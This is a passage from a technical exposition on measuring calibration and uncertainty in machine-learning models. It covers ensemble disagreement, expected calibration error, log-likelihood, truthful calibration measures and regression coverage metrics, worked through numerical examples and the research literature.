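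Some of these pairs consisted of models trained on entirely different features. Two such models can each be right given their own features and still disagree. The procedure can bring them into agreement because it pools their information. It applies each correction to a group defined by both models' forecasts, so the first model's corrected forecast for a person depends on what the second would predict for that person, and thus indirectly on the second model's features.

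#### What it leaves open

Two models can agree after the procedure and still be wrong. The procedure can't distinguish the rain world in which each day's chance is 50% from the one in which it is fixed in advance at 0 or 1. It can even move σ further from its true value. Suppose that the fifth of the population in the table consists of two equal halves with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that neither model can tell them apart. The true σ is then 0.3 for everyone in both halves. The corrections lower the squared error, so the forecasts are closer to the true probabilities on average, but σ moves from 0.46 to 0.50.

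The procedure also needs data that neither model saw in training. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein show that the required number of cases doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many features they use. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, it grows as 1/(α³ε²). With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 this comes to 800,000, compared with 2,000 for estimating the rate in a single group of that size, though they call the requirement remarkably small. The COMPAS dataset has only a few thousand defendants. The results of Behzad and colleagues suggest that much less data is often enough, but they don't guarantee it.

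The models may also still disagree about a small group of people. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein discuss Kasey, who belongs to the last 1%. They can't say what Kasey's probability is, but because few people are in this position, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is most favorable to them.

The guarantee doesn't contradict the widespread disagreement researchers have measured between equally accurate models, because they kept each model within a fixed class, such as trees of limited depth. A tree with corrections added may no longer belong to that class. Reconcile repairs two finished models but doesn't make the pipeline consistent, so a developer who retrains at a new depth has a new model to reconcile.

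With more than two models, the order of reconciliation is itself an arbitrary choice. On a census-based data set on income, Behzad and colleagues got a final squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. On COMPAS, some orders left the share of people with conflicting predictions more than 10 percentage points higher than others did.

### Why members of an ensemble should disagree

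Disagreement within an ensemble can be a sign of calibration, whereas so far it has been a sign of error. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) prove that if an ensemble is calibrated, two of its members disagree as often as one member is wrong.

Each member of the ensemble predicts a label, and the ensemble's probability for a label is the share of members that predict it. If the ensemble is calibrated, then among the applicants for whom a share q of the members predict repayment, a share q repay.

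- **Disagreement.** Pick two members at random. The first predicts repayment and the second default with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse has the same probability. Together they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q).
- **Error.** Pick one member at random. Among the share q who repay, it is wrong with probability 1 − q. Among the share 1 − q who default, it is wrong with probability q. Its error rate is again 2q(1 − q).

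With q = 0.8, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 32%. Since they match at every value of q, they also match over the whole population. Without calibration, two members that each have an error rate of e could disagree on any share of cases from 0 to 2e.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100 neural networks, each trained on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. When the networks differed in both their training data and their initial weights, the average error rate was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. When only the order of the training data differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Error and disagreement matched less closely in the second case, and the ensemble was also less well calibrated.

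The identity shows why the consistency axiom has to apply to σ and not to the members' predictions. The variance of the outcome at a given q is q(1 − q), so two members of a calibrated ensemble disagree with probability 2σ². If 80% of a group repay, σ is 0.4, and two members have to disagree 32% of the time for the votes to match that σ. A second ensemble, trained at a slightly different depth, should also give σ = 0.4. Requiring the members to agree with each other would push the vote to 100% and σ to zero.

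For example, the hundred models all predicted repayment for people with a 55% chance of repaying, so they never disagreed but were wrong 45% of the time.

Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so it seems the identity could be used to estimate a model's error rate on new, unlabeled data. Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this is circular. The identity holds only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires labels, which an analyst could use to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

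Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included cases with more disagreement, even on ordinary test images, and was worse still on a set that mixed in photographs from another source. The assumption is therefore least safe in the cases where a warning would be most useful. They also show that the identity holds for any single model that outputs probabilities, because an ensemble's disagreement rate is just the error rate that its own probabilities predict.

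Disagreement can still be useful for ranking models when the calibration assumption fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, includes two image collections on which the assumption clearly fails. The rank correlation between agreement-based predictions and actual performance was 0.93 on one and 0.98 on the other, where calibration was worse. An analyst could use agreement to pick the better of two models without relying on it to estimate either model's error rate.

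### The objection from epistemic uncertainty

One might object that the consistency axiom treats useful information as a defect. When reasonable pipelines disagree about a person, the data do not determine the answer, and the person's uncertainty estimate ought to reflect that. Kirsch and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty this way, as a guide to whether a user should trust a model's prediction. A developer who removes the disagreement, for instance by restricting the model until every setting gives the same answer, may hide the evidence of ignorance without reducing the ignorance itself.

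Rosenblatt and Witter can reply that σ is meant to describe only the variability inherent in a person's outcomes, not the differences between models. Suppose three pipelines predict scores of 70, 75 and 80 for the steady student, and all give the correct σ of 3. They satisfy both axioms even though their predicted scores differ. That difference is worth reporting, but it doesn't make the student's results more variable.

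If the developer instead combines the two kinds of uncertainty with the formula of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the variance becomes 9 + 16.7 = 25.7 and σ rises to about 5.1. This larger σ may better indicate the size of the prediction error, but it describes the student incorrectly and violates the calibration axiom.

The reply works for σ as Rosenblatt and Witter define it, but it also limits the argument for consistency, which needs a target that is the same for every pipeline. Epistemic uncertainty has no such target, because it depends partly on the model. Predictions from a deep tree fitted to 200 students may warrant more uncertainty than those from a shallow one. If a developer reports a combined σ of 5.1 at one depth and 7 at another, both numbers can be right, but under the axiom the difference would wrongly count as a fault.

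Disagreement about σ itself is different. If three pipelines state σ as 2, 3 and 10 for the same student, at least one must be off by 4 points or more, so the axiom correctly treats the spread as an error. The objection is also correct that the spread is informative, since it shows that the data or the methods don't determine this student's variability. A developer can address both points by reporting σ with its standard deviation across pipelines, which the benchmark already computes for each person as sᵢ.

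## Measuring calibration in classification

For a yes-or-no outcome the stated probability p̂ determines σ, so most calibration tests for classifiers check p̂ directly. A model passes if the outcome occurs in 80% of the cases with p̂ = 0.8, and likewise for every other value. Its σ then also passes the uncertainty-conditional test, because the mean squared error among cases with forecast p̂ is

p̂(1 − p̂)² + (1 − p̂)p̂² = p̂(1 − p̂) = σ².

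The test on p̂ is stricter than the test on σ. For example, it rejects a constant forecast of 0.5 for borrowers who all repay.

### The top answer, each class and the whole vector

A classifier with three or more classes gives a probability for each class, and researchers disagree about which of these probabilities must be accurate. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) distinguish three requirements in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*. Confidence calibration covers only the class with the highest probability, which should be correct 70% of the time when that probability is 0.7. Classwise calibration requires the probabilities for each class, taken separately, to match how often that class occurs. Multiclass calibration covers the whole vector, so among cases with predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the three classes should occur 70%, 10% and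 20% of the time.

Multiclass calibration implies the other two, but classwise calibration doesn't guarantee that the top answer is calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues show this with 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Stated probabilities | Actual cases in each class |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

The predictions are calibrated for each class separately. For example, 20 cases have a stated probability of 0.4 for the first class, and eight of them, or 40%, belong to it. But the most probable class has a stated probability of 0.4 in the first and third groups, and it is correct in only seven of their 20 cases, or 35%.

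Silva Filho and colleagues describe the three requirements as equivalent when there are only two classes, but confidence calibration is weaker even then. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 0.8 chance of repayment for one group and 0.2 for another of equal size, while the true rates are 0.9 and 0.3. The top answer has a predicted probability of 0.8 in both groups. It is correct 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second, which averages to 80%. Confidence calibration therefore holds, although both forecasts are 0.1 too low. The test on σ also misses this error, since σ is 0.4 in both groups.

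The choice of requirement depends on which probabilities people act on. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else. The 10% may matter most to the doctor, and confidence calibration doesn't check it. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove that with n classes, every common measure of top-answer and classwise error can be zero while the error of the whole vector is at least √(0.99 − 1/n). With ten classes, that lower bound is 0.94, and the largest possible error is 1.41. Checking the whole vector takes far more data when there are many classes, because few cases have similar vectors.

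### The expected calibration error

The most widely used measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares the average stated probability p̄ₘ in each bin m with the observed frequency ȳₘ. With nₘ of the N cases in bin m,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) |ȳₘ − p̄ₘ|.

Suppose a model makes 50 forecasts at 0.8, of which 35 are correct, and 50 at 0.6, of which 33 are correct. The observed frequencies are 0.70 and 0.66, so the absolute gaps are 0.10 and 0.06 and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.08. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. Here it would show that the model is overconfident at 0.8 and underconfident at 0.6, which can't be determined from the ECE.

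Wide bins can hide errors because a model may overstate the probability in one half of a bin and understate it in the other, so that the errors cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also show that for any choice of bins, a model with a continuous range of outputs can have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. When they recalibrated a neural network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins but at least twice that with finer bins.

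Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few cases and its observed frequency is noisy. The absolute value in the formula turns this noise into apparent error. Suppose a bin contains ten cases, each with a stated and true probability of 0.5. The number of positive outcomes differs from five by 1.23 on average, so the expected gap is about 0.12 even though the forecasts are perfect. The expected gap falls to 0.04 with 100 cases and 0.013 with 1,000.

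This bias matters for data sets of the size that fairness researchers use. The German credit file in the FairlyUncertain benchmark has 1,000 cases. If a developer held out 200 of them and sorted them into ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model could have an expected ECE of up to about 0.09.

The bias doesn't cancel when a developer compares two models on the same data, because, as Gruber and Buettner show, it is largest for well-calibrated models. Suppose a model predicts 0.9 where the true probability is 0.5, again with ten cases per bin. The average measured gap is 0.40, which is correct, because chance almost never pushes the observed frequency above 0.9. If the developer then corrects the forecasts to 0.5, the true error falls by 0.40 to zero, but the measured error falls by only 0.28 to 0.12.

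### Measures that correct for noise or avoid bins

An analyst can estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues study a formula from meteorology that does this for the squared error. If a model gives the forecast s to nₛ cases, of which a share ȳₛ have a positive outcome, the estimate is

Σₛ (nₛ / N) [ (s − ȳₛ)² − ȳₛ(1 − ȳₛ) / (nₛ − 1) ].

The subtracted term estimates the variance of the observed frequency. For ten cases at 0.5, the uncorrected squared gap and the correction both average 0.025, so the bias disappears. In the example with 100 forecasts, the correction reduces the squared error from 0.0068 to 0.0024, or from 0.082 to 0.049 after taking square roots. The term for the forecasts at 0.6 becomes slightly negative, which means their gap is smaller than expected from chance.

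Kumar and colleagues prove that with B possible forecasts, the number of cases needed for a reliable estimate grows roughly as √B with this correction and as B without it. The correction can't recover errors that cancel within a bin, so they recommend limiting the model to a small set of output values, which makes the error measurable. To do this, they fit a smooth function that recalibrates the model's outputs, sort the results into bins and replace each result with its bin average.

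Kernel methods compare similar forecasts without sorting them into bins. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, imagine drawing an artificial outcome for each case from the model's own forecast. If the model is calibrated, the pairs of forecasts and real outcomes have the same distribution as the pairs of forecasts and artificial ones. Their kernel calibration error measures the difference between the two distributions. For yes-or-no outcomes and a suitable kernel, an analyst can estimate its square, up to a constant factor, by averaging

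k(p̂ᵢ, p̂ⱼ) (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)(yⱼ − p̂ⱼ)

over all pairs of different cases i and j. The kernel k is a weight that is close to 1 for similar forecasts and shrinks as they move apart. For a calibrated model the product of two independent errors averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. If the model overstates the probability throughout some range, most errors there are negative and their products positive. The analyst still has to choose how quickly the weight shrinks, which is a similar decision to choosing a bin width. The estimate can also be negative, which makes it harder to interpret as an amount of error.

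The Kolmogorov–Smirnov calibration error, which Gruber and Buettner include in their comparison, needs neither bins nor a kernel. An analyst orders the cases by stated probability, keeps running totals of the stated probabilities and of the correct answers, and divides the largest gap between the two totals by the number of cases. In the example, the 50 forecasts at 0.6 add up to 30 and 33 of the answers are correct, a gap of 3. After the forecasts at 0.8, the totals are 70 and 68, a gap of 2. The error is therefore 3/100, or 0.03. This is lower than the ECE of 0.08 because the underconfidence at 0.6 partly offsets the overconfidence at 0.8.

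### Whether the gap could be chance

A significance test avoids much of the trouble with bias by asking only whether a calibrated model could plausibly have produced the measured error. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a version that works with any measure:

1. Compute the measure on the real outcomes.
2. Keep the forecasts and draw new outcomes at random, with the stated probabilities.
3. Compute the measure on the new outcomes, and repeat step 2 many times.
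4. Take the share of repetitions with a larger error than the real one as the p-value.

The simulated outcomes come from a model that is calibrated by construction, and its measured error contains the same noise as the real model's. The simulation would give an average ECE of about 0.05 for the 100 forecasts, and about one repetition in six would reach 0.08. An ECE of 0.08 is therefore weak evidence that the real model is miscalibrated.

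The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all bins and classes. Silva Filho and colleagues apply it to an invented set of 30 cases with three classes and get a total of 25.3, with a p-value of 0.0003. For the same cases, the simulation test on the classwise ECE gives a p-value of 0.016. The smaller p-value is misleading because two-thirds of the total comes from one class in one bin, where 0.4 cases were expected and three occurred, and the test's chi-squared approximation is unreliable for such small counts. They intend the example only as an illustration and cite evidence that the test works well with more than 400 cases.

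With enough data, any of these tests will reject a model whose calibration errors are too small to matter, so an analyst also needs to estimate how large the errors are.

### Why the benchmark uses negative log-likelihood

Besides their grouped test, Rosenblatt and Witter measure calibration by the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which they call a canonical way to judge how well probabilities fit the data. For a predicted probability p̂, the NLL is −ln p̂ if the outcome occurs and −ln(1 − p̂) if it doesn't, averaged over the test cases. It needs no bins because it scores each case separately. It is also a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the model states the true probability.

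Some methods in the benchmark return a σ and a predicted label but no probability, so Rosenblatt and Witter convert σ into one. Solving σ² = p(1 − p) for p gives

p = (1 ± √(1 − 4σ²)) / 2.

For σ = 0.4, the solutions are 0.2 and 0.8. Rosenblatt and Witter take the one closer to the predicted label, so an applicant predicted to repay gets a repayment probability of 0.8. The NLL is then 0.22 if the applicant repays and 1.61 if not.

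The conversion assumes that σ is a standard deviation, and it has no real solution when σ is above 0.5. For methods whose output isn't a standard deviation, such as the selective ensemble, Rosenblatt and Witter advise relying on the grouped test.

Very small values of σ cause a different problem. The hundred models described earlier all predict repayment for people with a 55% chance of repaying. Their disagreement is zero, which converts to p = 1, so a single default makes the NLL infinite. Software can avoid this by capping the probabilities, but the score then depends on the cap. The average NLL for this group is 2.1 with a cap of 0.99 and 3.1 with a cap of 0.999. An ensemble with a very high NLL is certainly overconfident, but the exact figure may be a poor measure of how overconfident it is.

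The benchmark also includes a method that trains its model by minimizing NLL. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that this makes its good NLL on test data unsurprising.

### NLL mixes calibration with informativeness

A forecast can be calibrated without distinguishing between cases, and NLL penalizes such a forecast heavily. Suppose two equal groups of borrowers have true repayment rates of 0.9 and 0.1. One model predicts 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, so it is miscalibrated by 0.1 in both. Another predicts 0.5 for everyone and is calibrated, since half of all borrowers repay, but its NLL is higher, at 0.69 against 0.36.

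A proper score splits into two parts that explain this result. If C is the actual frequency among cases that share a forecast, then

expected score = calibration loss + refinement loss.

The calibration loss is the average distance between the forecasts and C. For NLL and a yes-or-no outcome, this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, C ln(C/p̂) + (1 − C) ln((1 − C)/(1 − p̂)). The refinement loss is the model's score if each forecast were replaced with C. It is high when cases with different outcomes share a forecast.

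The refinement loss has two sources. Some of it is irreducible, because the outcome would be uncertain even if the true probabilities were known. The rest, labeled "lost distinctions" in the table, arises because the model gives the same forecast to cases whose true probabilities differ.

| Forecasts for the two groups | ECE | NLL | Calibration loss | Lost distinctions | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
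| 0.9 and 0.1 (true rates) | 0 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.362 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 |

Real models usually have all three kinds of loss. In an example with ten cases and three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues get an NLL of 1.12, of which 0.29 is calibration loss and 0.83 is refinement loss. The refinement loss includes 0.64 that is irreducible. The other 0.19 comes from six cases that received the same forecast despite having different true probabilities.

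This mixing is a fault if the aim is to check whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. But the calibration axiom requires the true σ, which is 0.3 for everyone in the example. The model that predicts 0.8 and 0.2 gives σ = 0.4, which is closer than the σ = 0.5 from the model that predicts 0.5. NLL ranks the two correctly by this standard, but ECE doesn't. More generally, the irreducible loss is the same for every model that uses the same features, so a difference in expected NLL between two models shows which is closer to the true probabilities. This supports Rosenblatt and Witter's choice of NLL for comparing methods within a data set.

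The level of the score is much harder to interpret. An NLL of 0.69 could come from a perfect model of coin tosses or an uninformative model of something predictable. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make the same point about squared error. So an analyst can't use NLL to tell whether a model satisfies the axiom, or to compare its calibration on two data sets.

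A better NLL doesn't guarantee a better σ either. Reconcile's corrections can move forecasts closer to the true probabilities on average while moving σ further from its true value.

Gruber and Buettner use the decomposition to measure improvements in calibration without estimating the calibration loss. If a developer recalibrates a model with a function that never maps two different forecasts to the same value, the groups of cases that share a forecast stay the same. The refinement loss therefore stays the same too, and any change in the score comes from calibration. Changing 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 in the example lowers the NLL by 0.037, which is exactly the calibration loss. The estimate of this change does not systematically depend on the size of the test set, because the NLL is an average over cases. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting a proper score alongside ECE, since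 a model can get a perfect ECE by always predicting the overall class frequencies.

### Small changes and the nearest calibrated forecaster

The weaknesses of ECE have led theorists to ask what a good measure of calibration error should do. Gopalan and Hu say it should preserve the practical benefits of calibration, be easy to estimate from data, change little when the forecasts change little, and extend to more than two classes and to regression. They report that no known measure meets all four requirements and that ECE meets only the first.

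For them, the benefit of calibration is simple decision-making. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting wet incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true probabilities should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, even if the forecast is far from the true probabilities.

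*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a small change in the forecasts causes a large change in ECE. Two cases, a and b, are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for a and 1 for b. A model that predicts 0.5 for both is calibrated, so its ECE is zero. If it instead predicts 0.499 for a and 0.501 for b, each forecast is off by 0.499, so the ECE jumps to 0.499. Grouping the forecasts into equal-width bins doesn't solve the problem. With an even number of bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two forecasts and the error is about 0.5, but with an odd number, both fall in the middle bin and the error is zero.

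Błasiok and colleagues propose as the standard the distance from the model f to the nearest calibrated predictor g,

d(f) = min E|f(x) − g(x)|, over all perfectly calibrated g.

In the example this distance is 0.001. They call a measure μ of calibration error "consistent" if it is small exactly when d is small, in the sense that

A · d(f)ˢ ≤ μ(f) ≤ B · d(f)ᶜ

for some positive constants A, B, s and c. This is a property of the measure and has nothing to do with whether similar learning pipelines give similar σ. Most measures use only the forecasts and outcomes, while d also depends on the features. Błasiok and colleagues prove that s must then be at least twice c, so a reading of 0.01 might mean a distance of about 0.01 or about 0.1, even before allowing for the constants.

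One consistent measure is the smooth calibration error, the largest value of E[w(p̂)(y − p̂)] over all weight functions w whose values and slopes lie between −1 and 1. Without the limit on the slope, the largest value is the ECE. In the example, the ECE weights the forecast 0.499 by −1 and the forecast 0.501 by +1, so the two errors add up. With the limit, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002, so the errors nearly cancel and leave about 0.0005.

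The kernel error is also consistent when it uses a Laplace kernel, whose weight falls exponentially with the distance between forecasts, but not when it uses the more familiar Gaussian kernel. For binned estimates, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on d. A more complex version, the interval calibration error, is consistent, though *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that its wavy shape may limit its use.

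This tolerance can be misleading for the calibration axiom. The true σ in the example is 0 for both cases, yet a model that gives almost exactly 0.5 is nearly perfect under a consistent measure. The large ECE is a better indication of the problem here, but it would fall to zero if the model gave exactly 0.5 for both cases.

### Whether honest forecasts get the best score

A calibration measure can also give forecasters a reason to misstate what they believe, as the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). A forecaster judged on calibration over a short record can score better by ignoring relevant evidence and stating the more predictable frequency of a larger group.

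In an example from Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, the true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports these probabilities never repeats a forecast, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome and the ECE (without bins) is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.01 over 1,000 cases. Even always saying 0.51, which is miscalibrated, gives a lower ECE than reporting the true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues prove that under all previously known calibration measures, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error on any data set. A developer who picks the model with the lowest ECE may therefore end up with the least informative one.

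Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast have further opportunities to lower their ECE by misreporting. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) consider a sequence made of blocks of three outcomes: a fair coin toss, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the number of tosses that come up 1 typically differs from 50 by about four, which gives an ECE of about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the toss. If the toss comes up 1, the forecaster says 0.5 again for the certain 0. If it comes up 0, the forecaster says 0.5 again for the certain 1. Exactly half of the outcomes forecast at 0.5 are then 1s, so the ECE is zero.

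Proper scoring rules such as NLL don't have this problem, since honest forecasts minimize them by definition. But they aren't measures of calibration error. Haghtalab and colleagues require such a measure to be complete, meaning that the average error of correct forecasts vanishes as data accumulate, and sound, meaning that the average error of incorrect forecasts doesn't. Proper scores aren't complete, because a forecaster who correctly predicts 0.5 for a fair coin has an average NLL of 0.69 however many tosses there are.

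#### When all the forecasts come first

If the forecaster makes every forecast before seeing any outcomes, a calibration measure can be complete, sound and perfectly truthful. Hartline and colleagues construct one, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a boundary q, sums the errors p̂ − y in each bin, and squares each sum. It then adds the two squares, divides by N², and averages the result over all values of q between 0 and 1.

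The proof relies on the fact that variances of independent outcomes add up. If the true probabilities are pᵢ, the expected squared total in a bin is

(Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ))² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The second term, summed over both bins, is the same wherever the boundary falls and whatever the forecasts are. The forecaster can influence only the first term, and honest forecasts make it zero. The usual binned squared error divides each square by the number of cases in the bin, so its noise depends on how the forecasts are grouped, and a forecaster can reduce that noise by using fewer distinct values.

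For 1,000 cases from the population with repayment rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected error is 0.0001 for the true rates and 0.0031 for forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2. If the two groups are exactly equal in size, forecasting 0.5 for every case also gives an expected error of 0.0001. The measure removes the advantage of vague forecasts but doesn't penalize them, so an analyst still needs a proper score to distinguish the true rates from 0.5. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) covers outcomes with more than two classes.

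#### When outcomes arrive one at a time

For sequential forecasts, Haghtalab and colleagues proposed computing the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the time steps, averaged over all subsets. A strategic forecaster doesn't know which earlier errors will count, so they gain little by offsetting them. Honest forecasts are then optimal up to a constant factor.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in this setting. They illustrate this with n fair coin tosses followed by n certain 1s, under a measure that ignores the order of the cases. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, all the tosses come up 0, and a forecaster who honestly said 0.5 each time looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 0.5 during the certain 1s, exactly half of the cases forecast at 0.5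 turn out to be 1s. The full proof does not assume that the measure ignores order.

A forecaster can gain extremely little from lying, because lying may help only after a very rare sequence of outcomes. Gokul and colleagues construct measures for which the ratio of honest forecasts' expected error to the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the sequence grows. They take an ordinary calibration measure, subtract an allowance for sampling error, set negative results to zero and add a small multiple of the squared error, which is a proper score.

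*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) considers measures that also limit the losses of people who act on the forecasts, a guarantee the smooth calibration error lacks. Gokul and colleagues cite it as showing that exact truthfulness is incompatible with such guarantees too. These impossibility results don't apply to a lender who scores a fixed set of test applicants all at once, because no outcome can influence a later forecast.

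## Measuring calibration in regression

When a model predicts a numerical outcome, its predicted mean μ does not determine its predicted standard deviation σ. A predicted test score of 75 could come with any spread, so analysts have to test σ directly. Some measures compare the predicted variance with the squared errors, others count how many outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals, and others score the whole predicted distribution.

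To see how far the results can differ, suppose a test set consists of two equally large bins. The model predicts σ = 1 in the first bin and σ = 4 in the second. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and their root mean square (RMSE) is 1.2 in the first bin and 3.2 in the second. The model therefore underestimates the spread in the first bin and overestimates it in the second.

### Squared errors against stated variance

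The simplest check is to divide the mean squared error by the mean stated variance, which should give 1. In the example, the mean squared error is (1.44 + 10.24)/2 = 5.84 and the mean variance is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5, so the ratio is 0.69 and σ looks too large.

The mean squared z-score should also be 1, and here it is (1.44/1 + 10.24/16)/2 = 1.04, which looks fine. The two results differ because the second bin accounts for 16/17 of the stated variance, so it dominates the first check. Both bins count equally in the z-scores, so the excess in the first and the shortfall in the second roughly cancel.

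Levi and colleagues proposed a measure in which such errors can't cancel, the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE). An analyst sorts the cases by σ, splits them into N bins and computes the RMSE and the root mean variance (RMV) in each:

ENCE = (1/N) Σⱼ |RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ| / RMVⱼ.

In the example, ENCE is (0.2/1 + 0.8/4)/2 = 0.2. *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (2022) says an advantage of ENCE is that it can be easily read as a percentage of the stated spread. ENCE doesn't show the direction of the errors, so Levi and colleagues pair it with a reliability diagram that plots RMSE against RMV.

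The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) averages the gaps between mean squared error and mean variance without normalizing them. In the example, UCE is (0.44 + 5.76)/2 = 3.1, and the second bin contributes 93% of the total, although both σ values are off by the same percentage. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, warn that the lack of normalization makes UCE more sensitive to outliers than ENCE.

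### Coverage

If the stated distribution is normal, its 95% interval is μ ± 1.96σ. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. In the example, coverage of the 95% intervals is 90% in the first bin and 99% in the second, so it is 94% overall. The 50% intervals contain 51% of all outcomes. Both overall figures are close to their stated levels, so an analyst who looked only at them would miss the errors within each bin.

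The calibration curve extends this check to every level by plotting the share of outcomes below the stated p-th percentile against p. *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* introduced the quantile calibration error, which measures coverage within bins of similar σ and averages the absolute gaps between coverage and the stated level. In the example, this error is 0.044 at the 95% level because the gaps in the two bins no longer cancel.

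### Scores of the whole distribution

For a normal distribution, the average NLL is

NLL = ½ (⟨z²⟩ + ⟨ln σ²⟩ + ln 2π),

where the angle brackets denote averages over the test cases. This is the loss that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues minimized in training, averaged over the cases and with a constant added.

One common repair is to multiply every σ by the same factor. NLL is lowest when this factor makes the mean squared z-score exactly 1, so the best factor in the example is √1.04, or about 1.02. This barely changes σ and leaves ENCE at about 0.20, because no single factor can raise one σ and lower the other.

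The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the stated cumulative distribution F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt.

CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error. For errors far larger than σ, CRPS grows in proportion to the error and NLL in proportion to its square, so a single extreme error has much more influence on NLL. For a 95% interval, the related interval score adds the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. All three are proper scoring rules.

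The table shows the main measures for the example and for two alternatives with the same predictions. One uses the correct σ in each bin, and the other uses σ = √5.84 ≈ 2.42 for everyone.

| Measure | σ = 1 and 4 | σ = 2.42 for everyone | Correct σ, 1.2 and 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error ÷ mean variance | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared z-score | 1.04 | 1 | 1 |
| ENCE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
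| UCE | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 51% | 61% | 50% |
| NLL | 2.13 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| CRPS | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.24 |

The constant σ gets a perfect result on all four measures that compare squared errors with variance. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) makes the same point about ENCE and calls such estimates clearly not very useful. Levi and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the coefficient of variation of σ, which should ideally be high. It is 0 for the constant σ, but it is higher for the model with σ values of 1 and 4 (0.60) than for the correct one (0.45). Random values of σ would also raise it. NLL and CRPS rank the correct σ first and the constant σ last. Coverage gives the same order here, but it barely separates the correct σ from the values of 1 and 4.

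### The dispute over the calibration curve

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call a model calibrated if its calibration curve is a straight diagonal line. Their error score adds up the squared gaps between the stated and observed shares at several levels. They also describe a way to straighten the curve:

1. On data that the model didn't train on, find the stated percentile at which each outcome fell.
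2. For each level p, compute the share of outcomes at or below the stated p-th percentile.
3. Fit a curve R that never decreases to these shares, a technique called isotonic regression.
4. Replace each stated probability p with R(p).

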